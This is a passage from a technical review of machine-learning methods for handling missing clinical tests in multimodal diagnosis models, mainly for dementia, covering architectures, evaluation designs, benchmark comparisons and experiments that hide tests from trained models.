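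Attention masks can mix the two risks in the same way. Xue and colleagues apply the same masking to natural gaps and deliberately hidden features, so nothing in the network's input distinguishes them.

For a missing test score scaled from 0 to 1, Nguyen and colleagues recommend −1 as the placeholder. With images, an out-of-range value like −1 could make training unstable, so they use an all-zero or average image, which a real scan is very unlikely to match. When whole scans go missing, they hide the whole scan during training instead of scattered parts of it. They also leave about half of the training batches intact so that the network trains on plenty of complete data.

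### Feature tokens and modality tokens

A transformer reads a list of items called tokens. Xue and colleagues give each feature its own token. Kamalov gives each modality one token, so the woman's record becomes a list of three.

The difference matters when a modality is only partly missing. If the woman leaves her word-list test unfinished, a feature-level model can mask that one score. A modality-level model has a single token for cognition, and masking it would discard her other scores too, so developers have to fill in the missing one. Mendes, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, add that feature-level tokens make it easier to examine how the model uses individual features. In their lung cancer data, a modality-level model looked about as accurate as a feature-level one, but it fell behind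 when they removed the tumour-stage features.

Feature-level tokens require more computation because attention compares every token with every other. A layer needs about 153,000 comparisons for 391 features, but only 36 for six modality tokens. Mendes and colleagues therefore use both kinds of token for their kidney cancer data. Each clinical feature and each scan has its own token, while the readings for 10,270 genes share one.

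Kamalov compares ways of handling a missing modality in a small transformer with modality tokens. One version deletes the missing modality's token. Another replaces it with a learned placeholder vector specific to that modality. Both versions rely on modality dropout. Without it, training on complete records would never use the placeholder, which would keep its arbitrary starting values. A third version fills in the training average and adds a missingness indicator. All three versions, mean imputation, and multiple imputation predicted about equally well.

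With many modalities, the networks that convert each kind of data into tokens can make up most of the model. In *Unified Multi-Modal Learning for Any Modality Combinations in Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Feng, Gao and colleagues share one transformer among all modalities for this step and give each modality only a few parameters of its own. This cut the model from 74.8 million parameters to 11.1 million. It also makes new tests easy to add. For amyloid PET, the researchers froze the shared transformers and trained only PET's own parameters, and the model could then accept combinations with PET that were not in its training data.

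### Gates and generated models

*Interpretable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis via Multimodal Fusion of Regional Brain Experts* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MREF-AD, a model that divides the work among 29 small networks called experts. Fourteen take MRI measurements, with each expert covering one brain region. Another fourteen do the same for amyloid PET, and the last takes demographics. A separate gating network gives each expert a weight, and the model adds up the weighted outputs.

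When a modality is absent, the software sets the gate scores of that modality's experts to minus infinity, as an attention mask does, and the other weights grow proportionally until they add up to one. Suppose the MRI experts together have 30% of the weight, the PET experts 50% and the demographic expert 20%. Without PET, MRI would have 60% and demographics 40%. However, an MRI expert gives the same output whether or not the patient had PET, even though the best use of an MRI scan may be different without a PET scan.

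Fürböck, Weiser and colleagues (2025), in *No Modality Left Behind*, change the whole classifier instead. They work with four types of MRI scan from people with brain tumours. A hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, receives only a list of which scans are available, such as 1, 0, 1, 1, and generates an image classifier for that combination.

In training, the researchers pick a combination of scans at random, generate its classifier, measure the errors and pass the corrections back through the classifier to the hypernetwork. They keep each combination for ten training steps, because changing it at every step made training unstable. The classifiers resemble a set of separate models, but they all come from the same learned weights, so patients with one combination help to train the classifiers for the others. The usual alternative sets missing scans to zero and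 uses one fixed classifier for every combination, which Fürböck and colleagues say may reduce accuracy on complete data.

### Substitutes inside the network

Other designs fill the gap with a substitute vector rather than a test result or scan. *Flex-MoE* (2024) stores a learned vector for each missing modality under each combination of available ones, or 28 vectors for four modalities. It first trains general experts on patients with complete data, then uses patients with gaps to train experts that specialise in the combinations those patients have.

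Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, object that *Flex-MoE* gives the same substitute to everyone who is missing the same tests, however much their other results differ. If the woman and a healthier patient had taken the same tests and both lacked spinal fluid results, *Flex-MoE* would use the same substitute for both.

One way to personalise the substitute is to draw on similar patients. *M³Care* (2022) measures similarity in a way that depends on the prediction task and the modality. It then uses these patients' data to estimate the network's internal representation of the missing modality. For the woman, it would produce a vector representing her PET scan rather than an image of her brain.

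Wan and colleagues train one generator for each modality to reconstruct its vector when it is missing. Each generator uses attention to read whatever data the patient has. To train the generators, they hide one available modality at a time, reconstruct its vector and compare the result with the original by direction only, not length.

Reconstruction from the woman's own data can't add information about her, so the network should not treat the result like a real test. Wan and colleagues add one learned marker to observed vectors and another to generated ones. With four modalities, their model makes eleven predictions: one from all four together, one from each alone and one from each of the six pairs. The model weights each prediction partly by how strongly that prediction favours one diagnosis and partly by the reliability of its inputs. An observed modality has a reliability of 1, and a generated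 one has a learned reliability between 0 and 1. A pair's reliability is the square root of the product of its two modalities' reliabilities. For example, if an observed MRI is paired with generated spinal fluid data of reliability 0.25, the pair has a reliability of √(1 × 0.25), or 0.5.

### Products of experts

The weights in a gated model always add up to one, so losing a test doesn't by itself make the model less certain. A product of experts does become less certain when a test is missing. Each modality's network estimates a hidden quantity, such as how far the disease has progressed, and outputs a bell curve with a mean and a variance, which is larger when the estimate is less certain. The model also has a prior, which is a curve for the same quantity before any test results are included.

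Multiplying bell curves together gives another bell curve, after rescaling. Its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, is the sum of the precisions of all the curves, and its mean is their precision-weighted average:

total precision = prior precision + Σ (precision of each available modality)

combined mean = Σ (mean × precision) / total precision, with the prior included in the sum.

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the MRI network estimates 1 with variance 1, and the PET network estimates 2 with variance 0.25.

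| | Mean | Variance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MRI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PET | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Prior, MRI and PET combined | 1.5 | 1/6 | 6 |
| Prior and MRI combined | 0.5 | 1/2 | 2 |

With both scans, the mean is (0 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 4)/6 = 1.5. Without PET, the software leaves out that term and gets (0 × 1 + 1 × 1)/2 = 0.5. The variance is three times as large, and the estimate is closer to the prior. Adding precisions this way is justified if the tests' errors are independent. If two tests share an error, the model counts the same evidence twice and its variance is too small.

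A product of experts reduces training a lot because it needs only one network per modality. *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning* (2019) notes that a model without this formula would need up to 2ᴷ networks to combine K modalities. For Kamalov's six modalities, that is up to 64 networks instead of six.

However, training on complete data alone is not enough. *Multimodal Generative Models for Scalable Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2018) points out that different individual curves can produce the same combined curve. If the MRI and PET networks in the example swapped their outputs, the combined mean would still be 1.5 and the variance 1/6, but without PET the model would estimate 1.6 instead of 0.5. The paper proposes training on a mixture of complete records and randomly chosen subsets of the tests.

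*Multimodal Deep Learning Methods for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Cestari, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies this design to MRI and FDG-PET. The same classifier reads the combined curve whether the patient had one scan or both. Cestari found that ordinary joint training did no better than models built for a single scan type. The hidden estimates for patients with only MRI, only PET, or both were clearly separated, so the classifier received different kinds of input depending on which scans were available. Cestari tried two remedies: a penalty that grows as the single-scan curves move away from the two-scan curve, and an approach adapted from methods for making models work in unfamiliar settings. The second improved the results more consistently.

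Researchers disagree about whether an absent modality should have an expert. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) keep one in *PRA-PoE*. Their model reconstructs the missing features from the available ones, and the modality's expert computes its own mean and variance from the reconstruction. They expect experts with reconstructed inputs to learn larger variances and so get less weight.

But any extra expert increases the total precision. Suppose the model uses the woman's MRI scan to reconstruct a PET expert with mean 1 and variance 4. The total precision rises from 2 to 2.25, and the variance falls from 0.50 to 0.44, even though she has had no new test. Training may compensate by making the other experts less certain, but the formula doesn't require it.

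*CoPoE* (An and Jang, 2026) leaves absent modalities out of the product. Its model estimates 48 hidden quantities in four groups, for genetic risk, amyloid and tau, loss of brain tissue, and clinical stage. Every expert estimates all 48, so a patient without a spinal fluid test still gets an estimate for amyloid and tau, based on her MRI, genes and clinical record. The diagnosis also draws on a side branch, which passes the modalities' vectors directly to a second classifier and adds that classifier's scores at half weight. This branch puts zeros in place of absent modalities, which is a form of imputation.

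The two models also treat uncertainty differently. Yang and colleagues draw samples from the combined curve and average the resulting probabilities, so a wide curve tends to make the prediction less extreme. An and Jang's classifier uses only the combined means, after rescaling them. If a missing test shrinks all the means by the same proportion, the rescaling cancels the shrinkage.

### What the training data must contain

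Modality dropout is simplest with complete training data, but researchers also use it for patients with missing tests, hiding some of the tests those patients do have. Mendes and colleagues, by contrast, write that the method assumes complete training data.

| Study | Training records | Extra gaps made during training |
|---|---|---|
| Kamalov | Complete records only, from four-fifths of 307 people at a time | Random modalities, in two of five versions |
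| Fürböck and colleagues | 177 people with all four MRI types, some of which the researchers deleted | Random combinations |
| Xue and colleagues | Incomplete records from seven cohorts | Random features |
| An and Jang | 992 complete and 2,026 incomplete records | Random subsets of the available modalities |
| Wan and colleagues | 1,480 people from a cohort in which half had genetic data | One available modality at a time, to train the generators |
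| Yang and colleagues | 1,504 people, 37% with amyloid PET | None |

Designs that use substitutes for missing tests also need some patients who had more than one test. A generator can learn how PET relates to MRI only from people who had both. *M³Care* needs similar patients who had the missing test, and *Flex-MoE* needs enough patients with complete data to train its general experts. Zhuang and colleagues' dataset contains only people who had both MRI and amyloid PET.

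With natural gaps alone, some patterns of missing tests can be almost absent from the training data. Yang and colleagues warn that a model adapts to the common patterns, so its internal representation of an MRI scan depends on which other tests usually accompany it. Randomly hiding tests can create rare patterns, such as the woman's, from any of Kamalov's 307 complete records. But those 307 people had every test, so the model can't learn from them how patients whom doctors choose not to test differ from the rest.

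## How the loss of performance is measured

A model that accepts any subset of tests may still predict poorly from some subsets. Researchers measure this by hiding some test results from the model for patients who had every test, by raising the share of missing data in steps, or by evaluating the model on patients whose records were already incomplete. The same model can appear robust in one of these designs but not in another.

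### Hiding every subset in turn

The most controlled design starts with patients who have complete records. Researchers score the model on the full records, then hide one combination of modalities for every patient and score it again, repeating this for every combination. Kamalov's four optional modalities, for example, give 15 combinations. Because the patients, their outcomes and the model stay the same, any change in the score must come from the hidden data.

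Hooman, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, measured the loss of performance in a model that predicts death in intensive care from structured data (vital signs and laboratory values), clinical notes and chest X-rays. All 6,677 hospital stays had all three types of data. For the test patients, the researchers hid some of these types from the model without retraining it.

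| Data the model received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Structured data, notes and X-rays | 0.80 |
| Structured data and notes | 0.74 |
| Structured data and X-rays | 0.70 |
| Structured data only | 0.76 |

The model performed better with structured data alone than with structured data plus X-rays. Extra data can't make the best possible prediction worse, so the model must be handling this pair of modalities badly, probably because it was trained only on complete records. The gap between 0.76 and 0.74 is within the margins of error, but the one between 0.76 and 0.70 is not.

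This design is limited because it includes only patients whose doctors ordered every test. The experimenter also hides data without regard to the patient's health, so the data are missing completely at random. *GLR-MM* (2026), which hides hospital data in a similar way, notes that controlled hiding does not reproduce every clinical workflow, a caveat that applies to such experiments generally.

### Raising the missing rate in steps

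Researchers can also hide modalities at random from each patient and plot the score as the missing rate rises. *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026) raises the rate from 10% to 70%. The patients and outcomes stay the same, but the mix of missing modalities changes with the rate and may not match any clinic's. The score can also depend on why values are missing. In that paper, the proposed method kept an AUROC of about 0.85 up to a missing rate of 50% when values were missing completely at random, but only up to 30% when they were missing not at random.

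The missing-data rate has no standard definition. In *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025), a 20% rate with three modalities means that 20% of patients lack exactly one and another 20% lack exactly two, so 60% of records stay complete. In *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the software drops each modality with a probability of 20%, which would leave 0.8³, or 51%, of such records complete. Both rules remove about a fifth of the modalities. *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead counts patients with a missing modality. Its rates start at 56%, the share of training patients who already lacked one of two modalities, which means 28% of the modalities were missing.

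Papers also differ on whether the training data have gaps. Hooman and colleagues hid data only in testing, which matches the situation where a model is built on a research cohort and then used in a clinic. Zheng and colleagues hid data at the same rate in training and testing, which matches a hospital training a model on its own incomplete records. The drop in performance then also includes the effect of having less data to learn from.

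### Testing on naturally incomplete patients

In the third design, researchers hide no data and score the model separately on each pattern of missing data already in the records. This preserves the real relationship between patients' illnesses and which tests they are missing, but each pattern comes from different patients.

Comparing patients who had PET with patients who didn't can make PET look useless or even harmful if the first group is harder to diagnose. Suppose a clinic orders PET only when the diagnosis is uncertain, and a model scores 0.88 on the patients with PET and 0.90 on those without it. When researchers hide the first group's PET data from the model, its score falls to 0.82, so PET raised the score for those patients by 0.06. Without PET, the model scores 0.08 higher on the second group than on the first, because the second group is easier to diagnose. The difference between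 the groups combines the two effects: 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02. Researchers can't measure how much PET would have helped the second group, because those patients never had it.

Scores can also depend heavily on which patients researchers include. Rheude and colleagues predicted death within ten years from one type of data at a time in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. Proteomics, which measures many proteins at once, gave an AUROC of 0.76 among people who had the data. The AUROC was 0.54 among all participants, with zeros filled in for those who lacked the data. Everyone without proteomics had identical inputs, so the model could not rank them against one another.

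### Summarising the scores

Suppose researchers test a model that combines cognitive tests, MRI and PET. They hide some of the results in complete records to reproduce the four patterns of missing data found at a clinic, and they count how common each pattern is there.

| Data available | Share of the clinic's patients | AUROC | Drop from complete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition, MRI and PET | 20% | 0.92 | |
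| Cognition and MRI | 40% | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Cognition and PET | 30% | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Cognition only | 10% | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Studies most often report the drop in a model's score from complete to incomplete data. This drop means little without the starting score, because a model that guesses at random has an AUROC of about 0.5 on both and so shows no drop.

The plain mean over the four patterns is 0.873. It counts a pattern that affects 10% of patients as much as one that affects 40%. Weighting each pattern by its frequency gives

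0.2 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.885.

This weighted mean describes the average patient at this clinic only. At a clinic where the shares were 10%, 20%, 10% and 60%, the same model would have a weighted mean of 0.839.

Neither mean shows that the worst pattern scores 0.80. But when patterns occur naturally, the worst one is often rare, so its score is unreliable. For example, a pattern covering 10% of a 300-person test set has 30 people. If nine of them have the disease, the AUROC is computed from 9 × 21 = 189 pairs, each made up of one person with the disease and one without.

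None of these numbers shows whether a better model could have avoided the loss. To find out, researchers need a comparison model trained only on the modalities that remain. Suppose a model trained on cognitive scores alone gets 0.83 on the same patients, compared with the combined model's 0.80. Of the 0.12 drop, about 0.09 then comes from losing the information in the scans and 0.03 from the combined model's poor use of the cognitive scores. The clinic should use the simpler model for these patients, but switching would raise the weighted mean only from 0.885 to 0.888, so the problem is hard to notice from that number.

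Theory explains how a combined model can perform worse than a simpler one. *Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that minimises the total squared error over all patterns of missing data. In any pattern where the model's rule differs from the best rule for that pattern, its extra error is at least the average squared difference between the two rules. A sufficiently flexible model could match the best rule in every pattern, but it would then have to learn each rule from that pattern's patients alone, as pattern submodels do. As a compromise, Yu and colleagues learn a preliminary rule from all patients and correct it using the pattern's own patients. They found this most useful when a pattern had few patients and its best rule differed substantially from the others.

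### Why pooled AUROC is not an average

Many papers report one AUROC for all test patients together, whatever data each patient had. This is not a mean of the scores for each pattern, because AUROC compares pairs of patients, and many pairs have different patterns. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, write it as

pooled AUROC = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij × AUROC_ij

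where AUROC_ij is the chance that the model ranks a diseased patient from group i above a healthy one from group j, and w_ij is the share of all diseased–healthy pairs of that kind. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the same breakdown for two groups of patients. If the disease were equally common in all four patterns above, only 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 30%, of the pairs would match patients with the same pattern. The table gives no information about the other 70%.

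The hypothetical hospital from the discussion of theory shows how misleading the pooled AUROC can be. Its indicator model assigns a risk of 0.652 to patients who test positive, 0.050 to those who test negative and 0.625 to those who are not tested. The AUROC is 0.85 among tested patients and 0.5 among untested patients, who all get the same score. The mean of the two, weighted by number of patients, is 0.74. The pooled AUROC is higher, at 0.80, because it also reflects the model's ranking of untested patients, who are often ill, above patients who tested negative.

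The hospital's complete-case model, which fills in the average test result, gives untested patients a risk of 0.294 instead of 0.625. It puts patients in the same order, so its pooled AUROC is still 0.80 and its AUROC within each group is also unchanged. Calibration by pattern shows the difference, because 62.5% of untested patients have the disease but the model predicts 29.4%. The Brier score among untested patients also rises, from 0.234 to 0.344. Sudjianto and Liu note that the Brier score averages across groups, so researchers can trace a poor overall score to the patterns responsible.

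### A simple baseline against 19 methods

Rheude and colleagues asked whether complicated methods for combining modalities beat a simple one under equal conditions. They rebuilt 19 published methods and tested them on nine datasets, each with 2,199 to 488,131 samples and two to 23 modalities. Four of the datasets are medical, and the other five contain video clips of people expressing emotions or opinions.

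The simple baseline, SimBaMM, is a masked transformer like those described earlier, with one or more tokens for each modality. All methods used the same networks to process the raw data. The researchers trained and tested each method on five different splits of each dataset, with no person in both the training and test data.

The baseline got 500 tuning runs to find good settings, and every other method then got 100 more, starting from the baseline's settings. This could favour the baseline, but the ranking stayed the same when, as a check, a rival method called AUG was tuned over nearly its full range of settings.

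The study treated a difference of less than one percentage point as no practical difference. By that standard, no method reliably beat the baseline. Coupled Mamba came closest, with an estimated 30% probability of being better than the baseline and 67% of being equivalent. For three methods, including AUG, the probability that the baseline was better was at least 95%. Coupled Mamba's probability of being better rises to 64% with a half-point threshold and falls to 4% with a two-point threshold.

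Combining modalities did not reliably help. The baseline had a 53% probability of beating the best single modality and a 41% probability of losing to it. On Symile, a dataset of intensive care patients, chest X-rays alone scored 0.645, while the baseline scored 0.643 with X-rays, laboratory tests and electrocardiograms. Similarly, Mendes and colleagues found that adding scans and gene readings to clinical data gave small and inconsistent gains in cancer patients whose data had natural gaps.

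The comparison across missing rates is narrower than the headline result, covering only Symile and three methods designed for missing data: IMDer, MMP and ShaSpec. The software fixed before training which modalities each patient would lack, so no model could see a patient's hidden data in a later pass. All three methods performed about as well as the baseline at every rate. On Symile, ECGs alone scored 0.496, no better than guessing, and laboratory tests alone scored 0.560. Hiding either one could reduce performance only slightly, so the dataset is a weak test of how well a method copes with losing an important modality. On HAIM, another hospital dataset, IMDer scored 0.690 and the baseline 0.660, with standard deviations of about 0.02.

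### Leakage in earlier protocols

Rheude and colleagues also found that some earlier results benefited from leakage, which happens when a model has access during training to information it should not have until testing. For example, IMDer generates features for missing modalities, and the instructions in its public code are to start missing-data experiments with a network already trained on the complete version of the same dataset. The network has therefore learned from the data that the experiment later treats as missing.

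Rheude and colleagues found two more problems in work on Crema-D, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Some researchers chose the best version of their model by its score on the test set, and the same speakers appeared in both training and test data. When Rheude and colleagues separated the speakers and chose models on a third set, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 67.3% for a method called DGL and from 76.6% to 65.9% for another called ARL. These drops are much larger than most of the gains reported for new methods. Crema-D is not medical, but the same errors can occur in hospital data when one patient has several scans or admissions.

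Weak comparisons were common in the surveyed papers. None tuned the settings of all methods or tested for statistical significance, and 21% reported error bars.

Leakage can also come from the clinical record. Hooman and colleagues left out discharge summaries because they contain the diagnoses the model was supposed to predict. Li and colleagues used discharge summaries to predict death in hospital on one of their two datasets, and reported an AUROC of 0.980. Doctors write these summaries when the stay is over, so that score is weak evidence of how early a model could identify patients at risk. Li and colleagues describe the test as retrospective.

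### MuteBench

Zheng and colleagues compared six published models on nine datasets of physiological and clinical data, including heart recordings, sleep studies, wearable sensors and intensive care records. They distinguished losing a whole modality from losing stretches of time within one, such as when a sensor slips off for a while. They tested each kind of loss at rates of 20% and 50%, which made five conditions including the complete data. They ran each model three times on each dataset under each condition, for a total of 810 results.

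The six models belong to three families. Channel-independent models process inputs separately before combining them. A shared-specific model, ShaSpec, separates the information that modalities share from the information specific to each. Mixture-of-experts models, including *Flex-MoE*, send each patient's data to specialised sub-networks.

Losing whole modalities reduced AUROC more than losing stretches of time on seven of the nine datasets. This is expected, since neighbouring readings contain much of the information lost in a short gap. On MIMIC-IV hospital data at the 50% rate, the three families lost between 0.041 and 0.072 AUROC when modalities were missing, and between 0.011 and 0.014 when only stretches of time were missing.

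When whole modalities were missing, the mixture-of-experts family had the largest drop in performance in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and missing rate. But the size of the drop is a poor guide to which model to use. On MIMIC-IV at the 50% rate, ShaSpec fell by 0.041, from 0.656 to 0.615, while FuseMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, fell by 0.075, from 0.811 to 0.736. A hospital would prefer FuseMoE because it still scored higher.

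Training also affected robustness. Maestro, another mixture-of-experts model, was trained with up to 40% of its inputs hidden. On a wearable-sensor dataset, its AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.931 at a 20% missing rate and to 0.864 at 50%, which is above the range used in training.

For one heart dataset, the researchers also filled in missing signals with a diffusion model, a type of generative network. This raised average AUROC by up to 0.038 when stretches of time were missing but lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when whole ECG leads were missing. The network reconstructed each lead from that lead's remaining signal, so it had no input for a missing lead.

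*MuteBench* is less useful for judging how AI performs in clinics that skip expensive tests. In most of its datasets, a "modality" is one channel, such as one of the 12 leads of an ECG, and the other leads record the same heartbeat. No other test duplicates an amyloid PET scan this closely. The gaps in the data are also random, and the researchers say they do not cover every way that data go missing naturally.

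### The case for specialised methods

Researchers continue to report gains from methods designed for missing data. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues extend the product of experts in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026). They multiply each modality's precision by a learned reliability between 0 and 1, so the model can give less weight to a poor-quality scan. During training, they hide modalities and train the model to bring its prediction from the remaining data closer to its prediction from the complete record.

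The researchers tested their model on a hospital dataset with four modalities, predicting death within 48 hours. Averaged over all 14 incomplete subsets of the modalities, its AUROC was 0.0155 higher than that of *Flex-MoE* (interval 0.0022 to 0.0288). Much of the gain came from training on incomplete subsets, which a simple masked transformer can also do. The reliability weights improved performance further on this dataset, but they did not dependably detect bad data. When the researchers corrupted the inputs, the weights responded differently across modalities and failed when the corruption was severe.

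Li and colleagues compared their method with 14 others on hospital records. It came first in every main comparison, and they report that it stayed ahead when 90% of patients lacked a modality. But when missing modalities were the only problem, its AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.923 for the next best method. This gap is not a practical difference by the one-point standard in *Fusion or Confusion?*. The method's lead over the next best was larger in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, at about 1.3 points.

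Specialised methods may have advantages that Rheude and colleagues could not detect. They tested 19 methods but no mixtures of experts, and they varied the missing rate on only one dataset, in which two of the three modalities were nearly useless. The differences between designs in *MuteBench* are also too large to dismiss. Among models of similar size at the 50% missing rate, ShaSpec averaged 0.803 over two datasets and *Flex-MoE* averaged 0.699.

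Beating *Flex-MoE*, as Palo and colleagues did, is a fairly easy test. Differences in training may also explain some of the spread in *MuteBench*, because each model kept its own training code, whereas Rheude and colleagues tuned every method. The results of the two benchmarks are therefore compatible. A poor choice of design or settings can lower AUROC by several points, while a specialised design has yet to reliably beat a well-tuned masked transformer by even one point. A convincing test would compare specialised designs with a well-tuned masked transformer on the same patients, separately for each pattern of missing data, and include a model built only for the modalities that remain.

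## Experiments that hide tests from dementia models

In 2024, Xue and colleagues removed different combinations of tests from patients' records and measured how well their dementia transformer still identified normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. They used the records of 8,895 people whom they had kept out of training, all from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), a database that pools records from US research clinics.

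Xue and colleagues hid MRI scans, memory and thinking tests, and several rating scales. The scales cover the movement problems of Parkinson's disease, depression, psychiatric symptoms such as hallucinations, and, in the Functional Activities Questionnaire, how well a person manages tasks such as paying bills. They chart the AUROC for each of the three labels under each combination of hidden data and conclude that the model's scores stayed reliable. With nothing hidden, the AUROC pooled over the three labels was 0.94 for the NACC patients and two outside cohorts together.

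This experiment was fairly easy because NACC records are detailed, so hiding one scale leaves many related scores in place. The three labels also describe how impaired a person is, whereas some hidden tests mainly help find the cause. The movement scale, for example, can point to Lewy body disease. Hiding it might do little harm to a prediction of dementia but much more to a prediction of the cause, which this experiment did not score.

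### One model against two dedicated models

Xue and colleagues also compared their transformer with CatBoost models, which combine many decision trees. They trained a separate CatBoost model on each of two reduced sets of features. The smaller set had the features available in all the test cohorts, including demographics, the Mini-Mental State Examination and a picture-naming test. The larger set added tests of memory, attention and planning that were available only in NACC and ADNI. The transformer ran on both sets without retraining.

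On NACC patients, the transformer performed about as well as the two CatBoost models, which were built for exactly the available data. On patients from ADNI and the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running community study in Massachusetts, the transformer's AUROC was higher for every label, by 0.02 to 0.21.

The transformer's advantage over CatBoost outside NACC could come from its architecture, the number of features it trained on or its training with missing data, and the comparison does not separate these causes. Training a second transformer on only the smaller feature set would separate them. Both feature sets also kept some cognitive scores, so the comparison tests the model without scans and most other data, but not without any cognitive scores.

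### Five strategies on the same 307 people

Kamalov ran a more controlled experiment in October 2026, using the 307 people with complete ADNI records. The model always received demographics and cognitive scores, and it predicted dementia within 36 months under each of the 15 patterns of missing MRI, PET, spinal fluid and genotype data.

The experiment had four steps:

1. Split the participants into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, so that each group serves once as the test group. Repeat with two more random splits, for 15 runs in all.
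2. In each run, train five copies of a small transformer for each strategy and average their predictions.
3. Adjust the averaged predictions with temperature scaling, which makes all of them more extreme or less extreme by one common factor.
4. Hide each of the 15 combinations from every test patient and score the predictions.

All five strategies use the same architecture and differ only in how they handle a missing modality: mean imputation, multiple imputation, mean imputation with an indicator, a learned placeholder, or a dropped token.

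| Strategy | AUROC, complete data | AUROC, data hidden | Precision-recall area, data hidden | Brier score, data hidden | Calibration slope, data hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.720 | 0.132 | 0.96 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.907 | 0.892 | 0.742 | 0.123 | 0.99 |
| Indicator | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.748 | 0.121 | 1.00 |
| Placeholder | 0.913 | 0.893 | 0.747 | 0.124 | 0.94 |
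| Dropped token | 0.915 | 0.895 | 0.758 | 0.123 | 0.90 |

Hiding data lowered AUROC by 0.015 to 0.028, but the predictions were still much better than guessing. Brier scores were 37% to 42% below the 0.21 that results from assigning everyone the average risk, and precision-recall areas were at least 0.72, compared with about 0.30 for random ranking.

The choice of strategy made little difference. Mean imputation had the worst AUROC, precision-recall area and Brier score, but its AUROC interval (0.855 to 0.904) overlaps heavily with that of the indicator version (0.872 to 0.922). Because all five strategies were tested on the same people, a paired test could detect a smaller gap than comparing these separate intervals can, but the gap would still be at most 0.016.

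Mean imputation did surprisingly well, although theory warns against filling in averages when the model is in use but not during training. One likely reason is that Kamalov hid the data without regard to the patients' health, so a scan's absence gave no clue that the model could miss by treating it as average.

Calibration also held up. The slopes ran from 0.90 to 1.00, and every interval included 1.

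All of these scores are averages over the 15 patterns, so one bad pattern can go unnoticed. If hiding all four tests lowered AUROC by 0.10 and each of the other 14 patterns lowered it by 0.015, the average loss would be (0.10 + 14 × 0.015)/15, or about 0.02, which is close to what Kamalov found. The averages also give each pattern equal weight, and eight of the 15 hide genotype, the test that affects the predictions least and that nearly everyone in ADNI has.

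### Small losses in ranking, larger changes for individuals

Kamalov also put hidden tests back one at a time and recorded how much each prediction changed. Restoring amyloid PET changed the predicted probability by at least 0.10 in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on the strategy. Restoring spinal fluid results did so in 22% to 29% of cases, MRI in 20% to 26% and genotype in 3% to 10%.

These changes can occur with a small loss of AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. For example, in an invented group of five people, the first two develop dementia and the other three do not.

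| Person | Outcome | Prediction with PET | Prediction without PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dementia | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| B | Dementia | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| C | No dementia | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| D | No dementia | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| E | No dementia | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Three of the five predictions change by at least 0.10, yet AUROC is 1 in both columns because A and B always rank above the others. The Brier score worsens from 0.077 to 0.127. If a clinic referred everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, it would refer B only if B had a PET scan.

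Without a PET scan, spinal fluid test or genotype for the woman at the memory clinic, the model may therefore rank her risk about as well as it would with all the tests, but give a noticeably different probability. A change of 0.10 shows that a test influences the model but, as Kamalov points out, the new prediction isn't necessarily closer to the truth for that patient.

### Models trained only on complete records

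Losses were much larger in an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, who classified 1,530 ADNI participants as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. Their model, MREF-AD, uses MRI, amyloid PET and demographics but no cognitive tests. They trained it and several other models on complete data, then removed all the MRI or all the PET measurements for the test patients.

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three diagnoses. MREF-AD scored 0.664 with complete data and stayed just above 0.50 when either scan was missing. *Flex-MoE* ended up at about 0.50. FT-Transformer, a general model for tables of data, fell to about 0.38 without MRI.

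The scores of logistic regression and a plain neural network dropped from above 0.60 to about 0.20. A model that called everyone cognitively normal would also score about 0.20, because 637 of the 1,530 participants were normal. These two models therefore lost nearly all ability to tell the groups apart, although they still had the other scan and the demographics.

Zhuang and colleagues also retrained MREF-AD without each modality, which makes it possible to divide its loss into two parts.

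| Situation | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with both scans | 0.664 |
| Trained and tested without amyloid PET | 0.596 |
| Trained and tested without MRI | 0.606 |
| Trained with both scans, tested without one | just above 0.50 |

Performance fell by 0.068 when MREF-AD was trained and tested without PET, because it lacked the information PET provides. It fell by about 0.16 when PET was removed only at test time. More than half of this larger drop therefore occurred because the model, which masks the experts for a missing scan, was never trained to predict without them. The same is true for MRI. A clinic without PET would do better to use the version trained without it.

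### When training and test patterns differ

Yang and colleagues did the reverse. They trained on patients whose data had natural gaps, then tested on patients with complete data, some of which they hid. The 471 test patients, from ADNI, had MRI, FDG-PET, amyloid PET and a table of clinical data, and the researchers tested all 15 combinations of one or more of these. Some combinations were common in training and others were rare.

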